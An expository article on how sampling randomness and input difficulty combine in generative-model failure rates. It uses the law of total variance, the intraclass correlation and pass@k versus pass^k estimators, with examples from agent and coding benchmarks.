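# Per-Input Sampling Variance and Across-Input Failure Rates in Generative Models

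## Failing by chance and failing on particular inputs

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new material, such as text, computer code or images, in response to an input. The models now used for writing, programming and customer service are mostly large language models, which generate text one small piece at a time and usually choose each piece partly at random. A model can therefore handle a request correctly once and get the identical request wrong the next time. There may also be requests that it gets wrong nearly every time. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) report an average failure rate, which doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure. A model with a 10% failure rate may fail about one time in ten on every request, or every time on a tenth of requests, and its users would have very different experiences in the two cases.

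### Where the randomness comes from

A language model takes in some text and computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example in which only four words can follow "So long and thanks for". The word "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the program always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, the same opening always leads to the same text, but that text tends to be generic and repetitive. The most common method is therefore sampling, which picks a token at random in proportion to its probability. The program adds that token to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the program samples again.

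OpenAI's developer documentation page *Advanced usage* describes its chat outputs as "non-deterministic by default". Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* warns developers that if they ask the same question several times, they will probably get different responses.

Different wording does no harm if every version is right. The trouble starts when a small difference early on leads to a different result, and this happens most visibly with agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can work through a task in many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues in which automated tests decide whether the fix works. One issue asked for a change to the part of Django, a web framework, that splits long lists into pages. Two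 runs of the model Qwen3-32B on this issue matched exactly for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The "search" run went straight to a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The "check" run looked through the whole directory, found the right place and passed the tests. (This happened at temperature zero, a setting that should in theory remove the randomness and in practice does not.)

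When one run of a task fails and another succeeds, nothing about the task explains the difference. Once a single token differs, the model computes all later probabilities from different text, and the two runs diverge. Bjarnason and colleagues expect this effect to grow as tasks get longer, but they leave testing that to later work.

### Inputs, runs and success probabilities

Telling whether a model failed by chance or because of the particular input requires running it repeatedly on exactly the same input. An *input* is the prompt or task the model receives, and a *run* is one complete attempt at it. A *grader*, usually a program, marks each run as a success or a failure.

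In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim, and gave each model 20 attempts at every task. Each input includes the company's database in its starting state, the tools the agent may use, the company's policies and a simulated customer with a request. The software restores the database before each attempt, because a change left over from one attempt would turn the next into a different task. A run succeeds only if the result passes every automatic check, so an agent that refunds the right customer but also alters another customer's order fails.

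Terminology varies a good deal between papers. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, call an input an "instance" and a run a "sample", while other researchers write of tasks, trials and attempts. The quantity underneath is the same. For an input x, the *per-input success probability* p(x) is the long-run share of runs on x that succeed, for one fixed model and set-up. In symbols, let r(x, y) equal 1 if the output y is a success on x and 0 if it is a failure. Then

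p(x) = E[r(x, y)],

where the expectation runs over all the outputs y that the model might produce for x. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, p(x) is a fixed number for a fixed input, even though nobody knows it exactly. Running the model again randomizes the outcome and leaves the probability where it was.

To estimate p(x), one runs the model N times, counts C successes and computes C/N. This estimate can mislead when N is small. For example, an input with a true success probability of 0.05 has about a 36% chance of failing all 20 of 20 runs, which would make it look the same as an input the model can never handle.

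The *average success rate* μ is the mean of p(x) over the inputs, with each input weighted by how often it occurs:

μ = Σ w(x) p(x),

where w(x) is the share of all requests that are x. This is the usual headline figure, often under the name pass@1. In the experiment of Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 had the highest, at 66.5%. That number averages over 507 separate success probabilities, and many different sets of 507 probabilities would produce it.

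### Two models that score 90%

Two imaginary models, A and B, both have μ = 0.9. Model A succeeds with probability 0.9 on every input, while model B always succeeds on 90% of inputs and always fails on the other 10%.

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 requests at random and runs each one once. Either model should get about 900 right. A bigger test of the same kind would not distinguish them, because both models have a 90% chance of success on each fresh random draw, so their scores follow exactly the same distribution. The tester can only tell them apart by running the same input more than once. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of accuracy scores in general. If two agents have the same failure rate, the score will not show which one always fails on the same few tasks and which one could fail on any task.

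The difference is obvious to a user who tries again. With Model A, a second attempt after a failure works nine times out of ten, so only one request in a hundred fails twice running and one in a thousand fails three times. With Model B a retry is a waste of time. The first failure already shows that the request belongs to the bad 10%, and the tenth attempt will fail like the first. (Model A's advantage does depend on the user noticing the failure. Somebody who receives a wrong but plausible answer has no reason to ask again, and for that person the risk stays at one in ten.)

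Suppose that 1,000 users each have their own randomly drawn request and submit it once on each of 20 working days. Each model runs 20,000 times and fails in about 2,000 of those runs. With Model A, about 880 users see at least one failure, on unpredictable days, and very few see more than five. With Model B, about 900 users never see a failure, and the other 100 see one every day.

Model B's failures are predictable only once somebody knows which inputs make up the 10% it fails on. Until then, a newcomer with a new request faces the same one-in-ten risk as with Model A, and cannot escape it by retrying. Rabanser and colleagues, drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering, hold that a system that fails in expected ways is better than one that fails rarely but unpredictably. This could be a reason to prefer Model B, but only after its failing inputs have been identified.

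An input is a *persistent failure* if the model fails on it in more than half of its runs, meaning its success probability p(x) is below 0.5. Model B fails persistently on a tenth of its inputs and Model A on none. The 0.5 cut-off is a convention, and it is slightly crude. An input with p(x) = 0.45 counts as a persistent failure, although three attempts would produce at least one success about 83% of the time.

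Real models show both patterns at once. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. An agent using GPT-5 succeeded in all ten runs on about 36% of tasks, in none on about 22%, and in some but not all on the remaining 42% or so.

The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. According to *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), random sampling can cause an agent to drift from the sequence of tool calls that successful runs tend to share, so that it fails a task well within its ability. Detecting and correcting this drift should help most on tasks where the agent has mixed results, but it will not help on tasks beyond the model's ability. The causal claim assumes that the randomness between runs is unrelated to anything else that affects success, but the practical distinction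 holds without that assumption. A developer should look for ways to make Model A's runs more consistent, but with Model B must first find the inputs on which it fails.

### From a mix of inputs to a distribution

Models A and B are extreme cases, and most models have success probabilities scattered between 0 and 1. Milletarì and Kundu use a small example to show how a mix of inputs turns into a distribution of such probabilities. Imagine that users only ever bring two tasks. One makes up 75% of requests, and the agent succeeds on it with probability 0.2. The other makes up 25%, and the agent succeeds on it with probability 0.8. Replace each task by its success probability, keep its weight, and the result is a distribution with weight 0.75 at the value 0.2 and weight 0.25 at the value 0.8. Its mean is the average success rate:

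μ = 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35.

No task in this population has a success probability of 0.35. Three quarters of requests are for tasks that the agent persistently fails, and the rest are for tasks that it usually gets right. Model A has a success probability of 0.9 on every input, while Model B has a success probability of 0 on 10% of inputs and 1 on the other 90%.

The success probabilities depend on the agent, while the weights depend on what its users ask for. A system's *demand profile* is the mix of inputs it receives in actual use, together with their frequencies. If the two tasks in the example swapped frequencies, μ would rise from 0.35 to 0.65 without any change to the agent. A benchmark that listed each task once would weight them equally and give a score of 0.5. Running each task a thousand times would make the estimates of 0.2 and 0.8 very precise, but the score would still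 be 0.5. Milletarì and Kundu make the general point that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

The effect of testing on the wrong mix of inputs depends on how success rates are distributed across inputs. Model A averages 0.9 on any mix, but Model B averages 0.9 only when the inputs it fails on make up a tenth of demand. If a new group of customers raises that share to three tenths, Model B's average success rate drops to 0.7, a risk that the old test result did not reveal.

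### The model, the set-up and the grader

The probability of success p(x) depends on the model, the set-up and the grader as well as the input, although the notation shows only the input. Changing any of these can change p(x), so a task is hard or easy only relative to a particular model, set-up and grader.

A task's difficulty can depend on the model attempting it, just as a school assignment can be harder for one student than for another, a comparison Milletarì and Kundu make. They tested Qwen3.8-27B on the business tasks of Li and colleagues before and after a round of further training. On the 104 banking-support tasks, its average success rate rose from 0.479 to 0.624. The observed rate rose on 69 tasks, fell on 28 and stayed the same on 7. Of the 97 changes, 46 were large enough to pass a 95% test. Some of the movement is noise from the limited number of runs, so not all 28 declines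 are real.

The set-up includes the scaffold, the software that passes a model's commands to the tools and returns the results. The model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the 500 software issues on average with the scaffold that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote, and 34.9% with another scaffold, R2E-Gym. Sampling settings also matter. DeepSWE-preview, another coding model, solved 31.4% at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature zero. An average over the same 500 issues can change only if the success probability changes on at least some of them.

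p(x) also depends on the grader, which is easier to forget. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) tested customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. A run passes if the database ends up in the right state and the agent's messages contain the required information. They concede that an agent could break the shop's policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass. A stricter grader would lower p(x) on such a task even if the agent's outputs stayed the same.

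A grader can also check for something the instructions didn't make clear. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the OSWorld instructions to spell out what the grading scripts checked, and the GPT-5 agent's average success rate rose from 0.576 to 0.681. With the vaguer wording, an agent could interpret the task in one reasonable way on one run and another on the next. Only some of those interpretations passed, so failures caused by a badly specified task can look random.

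## Splitting the variance within and between inputs

The variance of a set of outcomes is their average squared distance from the mean. When the outcomes are successes and failures, the variance divides exactly into a part from rerunning the same input and a part from differences between inputs. Models A and B, the two imaginary models that average 90%, have the same total variance, but Model A's comes entirely from rerunning and Model B's entirely from differences between inputs.

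### The law of total variance

Draw one input at random, with each input's chance equal to its share of demand, and run the model on it once. Let Z equal 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The mean of Z is μ. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, Z² always equals Z, so the mean of Z² is also μ, and

Var(Z) = E[Z²] − μ² = μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ).

The same reasoning works for a single input with success probability p. Its outcomes have mean p and therefore variance p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when half the runs succeed and falls to zero when all of them succeed or all fail. Averaging this over the inputs gives the *within-input variance*:

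E[p(1 − p)] = μ − E[p²].

The *between-input variance* is the variance of the success probabilities themselves:

Var(p) = E[p²] − μ².

When the two are added, E[p²] cancels out:

μ(1 − μ) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p).

Statisticians call this the law of total variance, and it is much older than language models. Miller (2024) applied it to language-model evaluation in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and the later papers in this section build on that work.

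Model A has p = 0.9 on every input, so its within-input variance is p(1 − p) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and its between-input variance is 0. Model B has p = 0 on 10% of inputs and p = 1 on the rest, so its within-input variance is 0 and its between-input variance is 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² + 0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² = 0.09.

Both totals must be 0.09 because the total depends only on μ. This is why one run per input could not distinguish the two models. It estimates the total but not the split, so an error bar calculated from such a test will look the same for both models.

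### What a second run adds

Suppose the tester runs every input twice. The outcomes differ if the first run succeeds and the second fails, or the reverse, and each case has probability p(1 − p). Across all inputs, the chance of differing outcomes is therefore 2E[p(1 − p)], which is 0.18 for Model A and 0 for Model B. In a test of 1,000 inputs, the outcomes would differ on about 180 inputs for Model A and on none for Model B. Even 20 inputs would usually be enough to tell the models apart, since Model A has a 98% chance of differing outcomes on at least one of them, and a single such input rules out Model B.

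Real models lie in between, so the tester has to estimate the split. The tester can estimate the within-input variance as half the disagreement rate between paired runs, then subtract it from the total variance, μ(1 − μ), to get the between-input variance. If a model averages 0.7 and its paired runs disagree on 20% of inputs, the total variance is 0.21, of which 0.10 is within inputs and 0.11 is between them.

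The *intraclass correlation* expresses the split as a single number, the between-input share of the total:

ICC = Var(p) / (μ(1 − μ)).

The ICC is 0 for Model A and 1 for Model B. If a model always succeeds or always fails, there is no variance to divide and the ICC is undefined. The name makes sense because the ICC is also the correlation between two runs on the same randomly chosen input. The probability that both runs succeed is E[p²], so their covariance is E[p²] − μ², which is Var(p). As Milletarì and Kundu explain, the runs are independent once the input is fixed, and they correlate only because they share its success probability.

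| Success probabilities | μ | Total | Within | Between | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: 0.9 everywhere | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B: 1 on 90% of inputs, 0 on 10% | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 | 1 |
| 0.2 on 75% of inputs, 0.8 on 25% | 0.35 | 0.228 | 0.160 | 0.068 | 0.30 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.33 |

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the ICC of agents on two question sets, usually with 64 runs per question. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for reasoning and tool use, GPT-4o with web search averaged 6.6% and had an ICC of 0.30, while GPT-5 with web search averaged 44.2% and had an ICC of 0.63. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents, GPT-5 again had the higher average (77.3% against 63.5%)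 but had the lower ICC (0.50 against 0.74). A language model graded the answers and nobody checked its consistency, so some of the within-input variance could come from the grader.

Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high ICC as a sign of reliability. They propose using it to choose between agents of similar accuracy, and argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too. I think this is wrong in general. Model B has the highest possible ICC because it always fails on a tenth of its inputs and always succeeds on the rest. Replacing it with a model that succeeded 99% of the time on every input would lower the ICC from 1 to 0, but accuracy would rise from 0.90 to 0.99, and there would be no reason to distrust that improvement. The ICC describes where the variance comes from and does not rank models. It also depends on the test, since a set of equally difficult questions produces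 a low ICC for any agent, as they acknowledge.

### How precise a benchmark average is

Suppose a benchmark has M inputs, drawn independently from the demand profile, and the tester runs each one N times. The observed pass rate on one input varies for two reasons. The success probability depends on which input came up, which contributes Var(p), and the N runs contain luck, which contributes E[p(1 − p)]/N. Averaging over M independent inputs divides both parts by M, so the variance of the benchmark average is

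(Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/N) / M.

The square root of this is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured average and the true μ.

More runs shrink only the second term. The first term comes from which M inputs the benchmark happened to include, and rerunning those inputs gives no information about the ones left out. With 100 inputs and one run each, the standard error is 3 percentage points for both imaginary models. With ten runs each, it drops to about 0.9 points for Model A but stays at 3 for Model B, because Model B's later runs only repeat the first.

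Miller works through the case where success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In that case, two runs per question instead of one cut the variance of the average by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

All this assumes that the tester wants to know about inputs beyond the benchmark. If only these M inputs matter, the first term disappears and the variance is E[p(1 − p)]/(NM), which shrinks toward zero with more runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test whose questions are all published in advance. Most benchmarks are meant to measure a broader ability, so the choice of questions is part of the uncertainty.

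A common error is to pool all NM runs as if they were independent. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, drawing each task's success probability uniformly between 0 and 1. The average over the 400 runs was 0.4825. Grouping the runs by task gave a standard error of 0.073 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.63. Pooling them gave a standard error of only 0.025 and an interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.53. The pooled standard error also doesn't fit the narrower question of the average success rate on these 20 particular tasks, for which the standard error was 0.020.

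The correct variance is 1 + (N − 1) × ICC times the pooled variance, μ(1 − μ)/(NM), so the pooled standard error is too small by the square root of that factor. Evenly spread probabilities have an ICC of one third, which predicts that the standard error will be too small by a factor of 2.7 with 20 runs per input; the simulated sample gave 2.9. This factor grows with N, so a tester who pools runs becomes more overconfident the more times they run each input.

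Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the pooled formula in their section on confidence intervals. For GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA level, with 53 questions and 64 runs each, it would give an interval of about ±1.4 percentage points. They report ±8.7 points, which fits a calculation that keeps the questions separate instead of pooling their runs, so they seem not to have used the pooled formula.

Related questions cause the same problem even when each is run only once. Some reading tests ask many questions about one passage, and some multilingual tests translate one question into many languages. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without accounting for such groups. Accounting for them tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. When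 inputs come in groups, M in the formula should be closer to the number of groups than to the number of inputs.

### Why a few runs exaggerate the differences between inputs

It would be natural to estimate Var(p) by the variance of the observed pass rates C/N, written p̂ here, but that estimate is too high on average, because

Var(p̂) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/N.

If Model A runs five times on each input, it passes all five runs on about 59% of inputs, four on 33%, and three or fewer on 8%. Every input has the same success probability, so the last group is no harder for the model than the rest, though a tester might conclude otherwise. The pass rates have a variance of 0.018, all of it from random variation between runs.

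The remedy is to estimate the luck and subtract it. The quantity p̂(1 − p̂) is on average slightly smaller than p(1 − p), by a factor of (N − 1)/N. Correcting for this and then dividing by N gives

estimate of Var(p) = variance of p̂ − (average of p̂(1 − p̂)) / (N − 1).

For Model A, the average of p̂(1 − p̂) over five runs is 0.072, and a quarter of that is 0.018, so the estimate is zero, as it should be. In a small sample, it can be slightly negative. With one run per input, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

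A larger benchmark does not remove this bias because, as Wang points out, averaging over more questions does not reduce an error that goes in the same direction on every question. Wang checked this by estimating the between-question variance of the difference between two models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The test treated about 1,000 answers per question as the truth and made the estimate from only five. Without the correction, the typical error was still about 70% after resampling the data up to 2,000 questions.

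The omission probably explains why the ICC estimates that Mustahsan and colleagues report for GAIA fell as they added runs. For GPT-5 on the hardest level, the estimate was 0.686 with two runs per question and 0.629 with 64. Their formula for the between-question variance leaves out the subtraction. If the true ICC were 0.625, that formula would give 0.684 with two runs and 0.627 with 64, almost exactly what they report. They advise at least 32 runs per question for complex reasoning because the estimates settle only then. Much of that settling comes from the bias shrinking as runs are added, so a tester who applies the correction may need fewer runs.

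### Measured splits

Wang calls the within-input part of the variance "prediction noise" and the between-input part "data noise". In Wang's comparison of a very large number of model pairs, prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise, so the variance from data noise was less than a quarter as large.

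This finding applies to the difference between two models' scores on the same questions, not to a single model's scores. Models tend to struggle with the same questions, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the shared difficulty, while the randomness in both sets of runs remains. If a model is compared with itself, the data noise is zero however much its success probabilities vary across questions. The finding is therefore consistent with that of Mustahsan and colleagues, who looked at one agent at a time and found ICCs above one half in most cases.

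The split also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, with a similar total at both. A calculation by Miller shows how this can happen. In Miller's example, the success probabilities on a true-or-false test are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which gives a within-input variance of 1/6 and a between-input variance of 1/12. At temperature zero the model always gives the more probable answer, so every probability above one half becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0. The overall failure rate stays the same, but the model now fails on the same questions every time, so the within-input variance falls to 0 and the between-input variance rises to 1/4.

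In long agent runs, however, setting the temperature to zero may not reduce variation. Bjarnason and colleagues made ten complete passes through the same 500 software issues with each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature. Temperature zero did not reduce the standard deviation of the scores (their typical distance from the mean) for any model and scaffold. For Qwen3-32B on one scaffold, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points, though ten scores are too few to establish that the noise increased. Some randomness remains at temperature zero, partly because of rounding and the way servers group requests.

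Across all 12 combinations, the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the gap between the best and worst pass ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. A reported improvement of two or three points between two single passes could therefore be luck. Every pass used the same issues, so this spread contains only within-input variance. If the runs are independent, the variance of a full pass is the within-input variance, E[p(1 − p)], divided by M. DeepSWE-preview on the R2E-Gym scaffold averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so its within-input variance is 0.015² × 500 ≈ 0.11, about half of the total variance of 0.23.

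That figure is rough, because ten scores determine a variance only to within a factor of two or three. Results for individual issues would give a much better estimate. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, noise estimates from whole-run scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates from question-level results.

Taken at face value, though, the figure shows that the standard error depends heavily on what the average is used to estimate. DeepSWE-preview's average over ten passes has a standard error of about 0.5 points as an estimate of its performance on these 500 issues, but about 1.6 points as an estimate of its performance on software issues in general, even if the 500 were a random sample. Wang criticises benchmark papers that report only the first kind of error.

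*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reasoning strategies (ways of prompting a model or organising its calls) on one model, and 12 models with a plain prompt, running each 30 times on six benchmarks. It then divided the variance of the individual scores among several factors in a fixed order: the benchmark, the system, the item, their interactions, the repeat and the number of tokens. "Repeat effects" accounted for only 1.2% of the variance for the strategies and 0.6% for the models, which could easily give the impression that rerunning hardly matters.

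A repeat effect in this analysis is a shift of a whole run, as when the seventh run through a benchmark goes better than the eighth across the board. Independent luck on each item mostly cancels out in a run's average, so the share of variance attributed to repeat effects can greatly understate the variance from rerunning. All of Model A's variance comes from rerunning, yet if somebody ran it repeatedly on 1,000 inputs and analysed the results this way, repeat effects would account for about 0.1% of the variance.

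The luck on individual items should end up mainly in the residual, which was 24.8% of the variance for strategies and 26.7% for models. This is an inference from the order of the analysis. Once each system has its own average on each item, and each run its own shift, what remains is mostly the scatter of single attempts around those averages. Potatmitis and colleagues describe the residual only as variance that no observed factor explains, and leave variance within individual problems to future work. A residual of a quarter also doesn't imply an ICC of three quarters, because the total variance includes differences between benchmarks and between systems, which the ICC of a single model on a single benchmark leaves out.

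## What pass@k and pass^k measure

When testers run each input several times, they often summarise the results as pass@k or pass^k. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs on the same input succeeds. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k succeed. Both scores depend on the average success probability and on how that probability varies between inputs, so two models with the same average success rate can have different scores.

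### Definitions

If a model succeeds on an input with probability p and its runs are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. For that input,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

The score for a whole benchmark is the average of these values over its inputs. The power comes first and the average second.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems that Codex solved with probabilities 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten runs per problem, the chances of at least one success are about 1.00, 0.84 and 0.05, and averaging them gives a pass@10 of 0.63. The chances of ten successes out of ten are 0.35 for the first problem and practically zero for the other two, so pass^10 is 0.12. The average single-run success rate is 0.36.

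With k = 1, both scores equal the average success rate μ. With k = 2, they lie equally far from it on either side:

pass@2 = μ + E[p(1 − p)] and pass^2 = μ − E[p(1 − p)].

Pass@2 is higher than a model's average accuracy by the within-input variance, and pass^2 is lower by the same amount. Model A has a 0.9 chance of answering each input correctly, so its within-input variance is 0.09, its pass@2 is 0.99 and its pass^2 is 0.81. Model B is always right on 90% of inputs and always wrong on the rest, so its within-input variance is 0 and both scores are 0.9.

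### Code generation and customer service

Pass@k comes from research on code generation. Chen and colleagues took it from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues and applied it to HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written programming problems. Each problem has several unit tests that check whether the code gives the right results, and an attempt succeeds if it passes all of them. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts each, it produced at least one correct program for 70.2% of them.

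Counting a problem as solved after 99 failures can be reasonable for code. Programmers try things, run the tests and fix what breaks, and Chen and colleagues regard repeated sampling as an approximation of that process. Wrong attempts use some computing time, and the tests identify the right one.

In customer service, by contrast, an agent's correct attempts don't make up for one that sends a customer's refund to the wrong account. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in τ-bench for this kind of work, where an agent has to handle the same request correctly every time. Other benchmarks have since adopted the metric. For example, one track of the 2026 CAR-bench competition ranks teams partly by pass^3.

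In τ-bench, a second language model simulates the customer. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the customer's to 1, so much of the variation between runs comes from the customer wording the same request differently. The pass^k scores therefore also reflect how well an agent handles these differences.

### Estimating the scores from n runs

A tester doesn't know p, but can estimate both scores from n runs of an input, c of them successful, for any k up to n. The method is to consider every possible group of k runs. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Then C(c, k) of these groups contain only successes and C(n − c, k) contain only failures, which gives

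estimate of pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose four out of five runs succeed and k = 3. The five runs form ten possible groups of three. Four of these groups contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.4. All ten contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1.

These estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over many repetitions of the test. The three runs in any group all succeed with probability p³, so the average over the ten groups also has a mean of p³. The overlap between groups affects the estimate's variance but not its mean.

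A simpler method, the plug-in estimate, puts the observed success rate into the definition. It gives a pass^3 of (4/5)³ = 0.512, well above the group count's 0.4. The group count equals 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3, because once the tester has set aside one success, only three of the remaining four runs are successes, and so on. The plug-in formula uses 4/5 all three times, as though the tester could draw the same successful run again. Milletarì and Kundu point out that reusing a run is not equivalent to getting a new independent result.

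The estimate of 0.4 is preferable because the group count is correct on average, even though a model with p = 0.8 has a pass^3 of 0.512. Such a model produces exactly four successes in five runs only 41% of the time. It produces five successes 33% of the time and three or fewer the remaining 26%. Over all these outcomes, the group count averages 0.512, while the plug-in estimate averages 0.585. The plug-in average is too high because cubing raises the estimate more when the observed success rate is above 0.8 than it lowers it when the rate is below 0.8 by the same amount.

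For pass@k, the plug-in formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k errs in the other direction. Chen and colleagues found that it underestimates the true value even when n is more than five times k. The error shrinks as n grows, so a model can seem to improve simply because more samples were drawn.

Li and colleagues ran each of their business tasks 20 times and chose the plug-in formula for pass^k over the group count because the group count is zero for any task with fewer than k successes. Higher values on other tasks balance out these zeros, so they are not a defect. The plug-in formula's bias can also be large when k is close to n. For a task with p = 0.9, the true pass^20 is 0.12, but the plug-in estimate from 20 runs averages 0.26.

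The plug-in formula's one advantage is that it varies less than the group count. On a single input with p = 0.8, five runs and k = 3, its typical error is 0.33, compared with 0.36 for the group count. Averaging over 100 such inputs reduces the random error but not the bias, so the typical error falls to 0.08 for the plug-in formula and 0.04 for the group count. The group count is therefore the better choice for a benchmark with hundreds of tasks.

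A tester could also run each input exactly k times and record whether any run succeeded. With n = k there is only one group, and Chen and colleagues confirm that the estimate is unbiased. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, wrongly calls this estimate biased but is right that its variance is high. Extra runs reduce the variance. With p = 0.8 and k = 3, making five runs instead of three cuts the variance of the pass@3 estimate for one input by more than three quarters.

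All these formulas assume that n counts separate attempts at the same input. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes what happens if a tester counts unit tests instead. Two hypothetical agents each submit one program. The first agent's program passes 4 of 10 tests, and the second's passes 2 of 5. The formula then gives a pass@5 of 0.976 for the first agent and 1 for the second, although each made only one attempt and neither program passed all its tests.

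### Why the average success rate is not enough

A separate mistake is to average over the inputs before raising the result to a power. For the three Codex problems, the average success rate of 0.36 would give 1 − 0.64^10 ≈ 0.99 for pass@10 instead of 0.63, and less than 0.0001 for pass^10 instead of 0.12. More runs would not fix this, because the calculation treats the three problems as equally hard. Averaging first makes pass^k too low, whereas applying the plug-in formula to each input makes it too high, so a tester who makes both mistakes cannot predict whether the result will be too high or too low.

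The blog post *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025) describes an agent that handles 70% of flight-rebooking requests correctly. It calculates pass^3 as 0.7³ = 34.3% and interprets this as the chance of handling three consecutive requests correctly. That figure is correct for three independently drawn requests, even if the agent's success probability varies from request to request. But pass^3 measures success on three runs of the same request. If the agent always succeeded on 70% of requests and always failed on the rest, its pass^3 would be 70%.

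The average success rate only limits the values that the two scores can take:

μ^k ≤ pass^k ≤ μ,

μ ≤ pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − μ)^k.

The upper limit on pass^k holds because p^k is never larger than p. A model reaches it if, on each input, it either always succeeds or always fails. The lower limit holds because the average of kth powers is never smaller than the kth power of the average, and a model reaches it if every input has the same success probability. Swapping successes and failures gives the limits for pass@k.

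| Success probabilities | μ | pass^8 | Limits on pass^8 | pass@8 | Limits on pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: 0.9 everywhere | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.43 to 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Model B: 1 on 90% of inputs, 0 on 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.43 to 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| 0.2 on 75% of inputs, 0.8 on 25% | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.35 to 0.97 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.50 to 1.00 |

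A caption in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) describes pass@k approaching 100% and pass^k falling to 0% by k = 10. This happens on a single input with a middling success probability. At p = 0.5, for example, pass@10 is 99.9% and pass^10 is 0.1%. For Model B, both scores are 90% at every k.

Both models fail on a tenth of all requests, but Model B has a much higher pass^8 because its failures all fall on the same inputs and it never fails on the others. A higher pass^k therefore doesn't always mean fewer failures. If two models have the same average success rate, the one with the higher pass^k usually has more concentrated failures. This always holds for k = 2, because pass^2 equals μ² plus the between-input variance, but there are exceptions for larger k.

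### Two early results

The first pass^k results show how much the score depends on differences between tasks. In 2024, Yao and colleagues tested 12 models on the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench. The best model, gpt-4o, averaged 61.2%, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. They took the drop as evidence that the agent was inconsistent, and it was, since a model that always succeeded or always failed on each task would have had a pass^8 equal to its average. But if every task had had the same success probability, pass^8 would have been 0.612^8, or about 2%. The measured value was roughly twelve times that, so the tasks must have differed widely in their success probabilities.

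These two figures don't determine how the success probabilities were distributed across tasks. Suppose the agent always succeeded on a quarter of tasks and succeeded 48% of the time on the rest. Its average would be 61% and its pass^8 would be 25%. If it succeeded 88% of the time on 70% of tasks and never on the other 30%, its average would be 62% and its pass^8 would still be 25%. The intraclass correlation, which is the between-input share of the total variance, is about 0.2 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. Pass@8 would distinguish the two cases, because it is 70% in the second and above 99% in the first.

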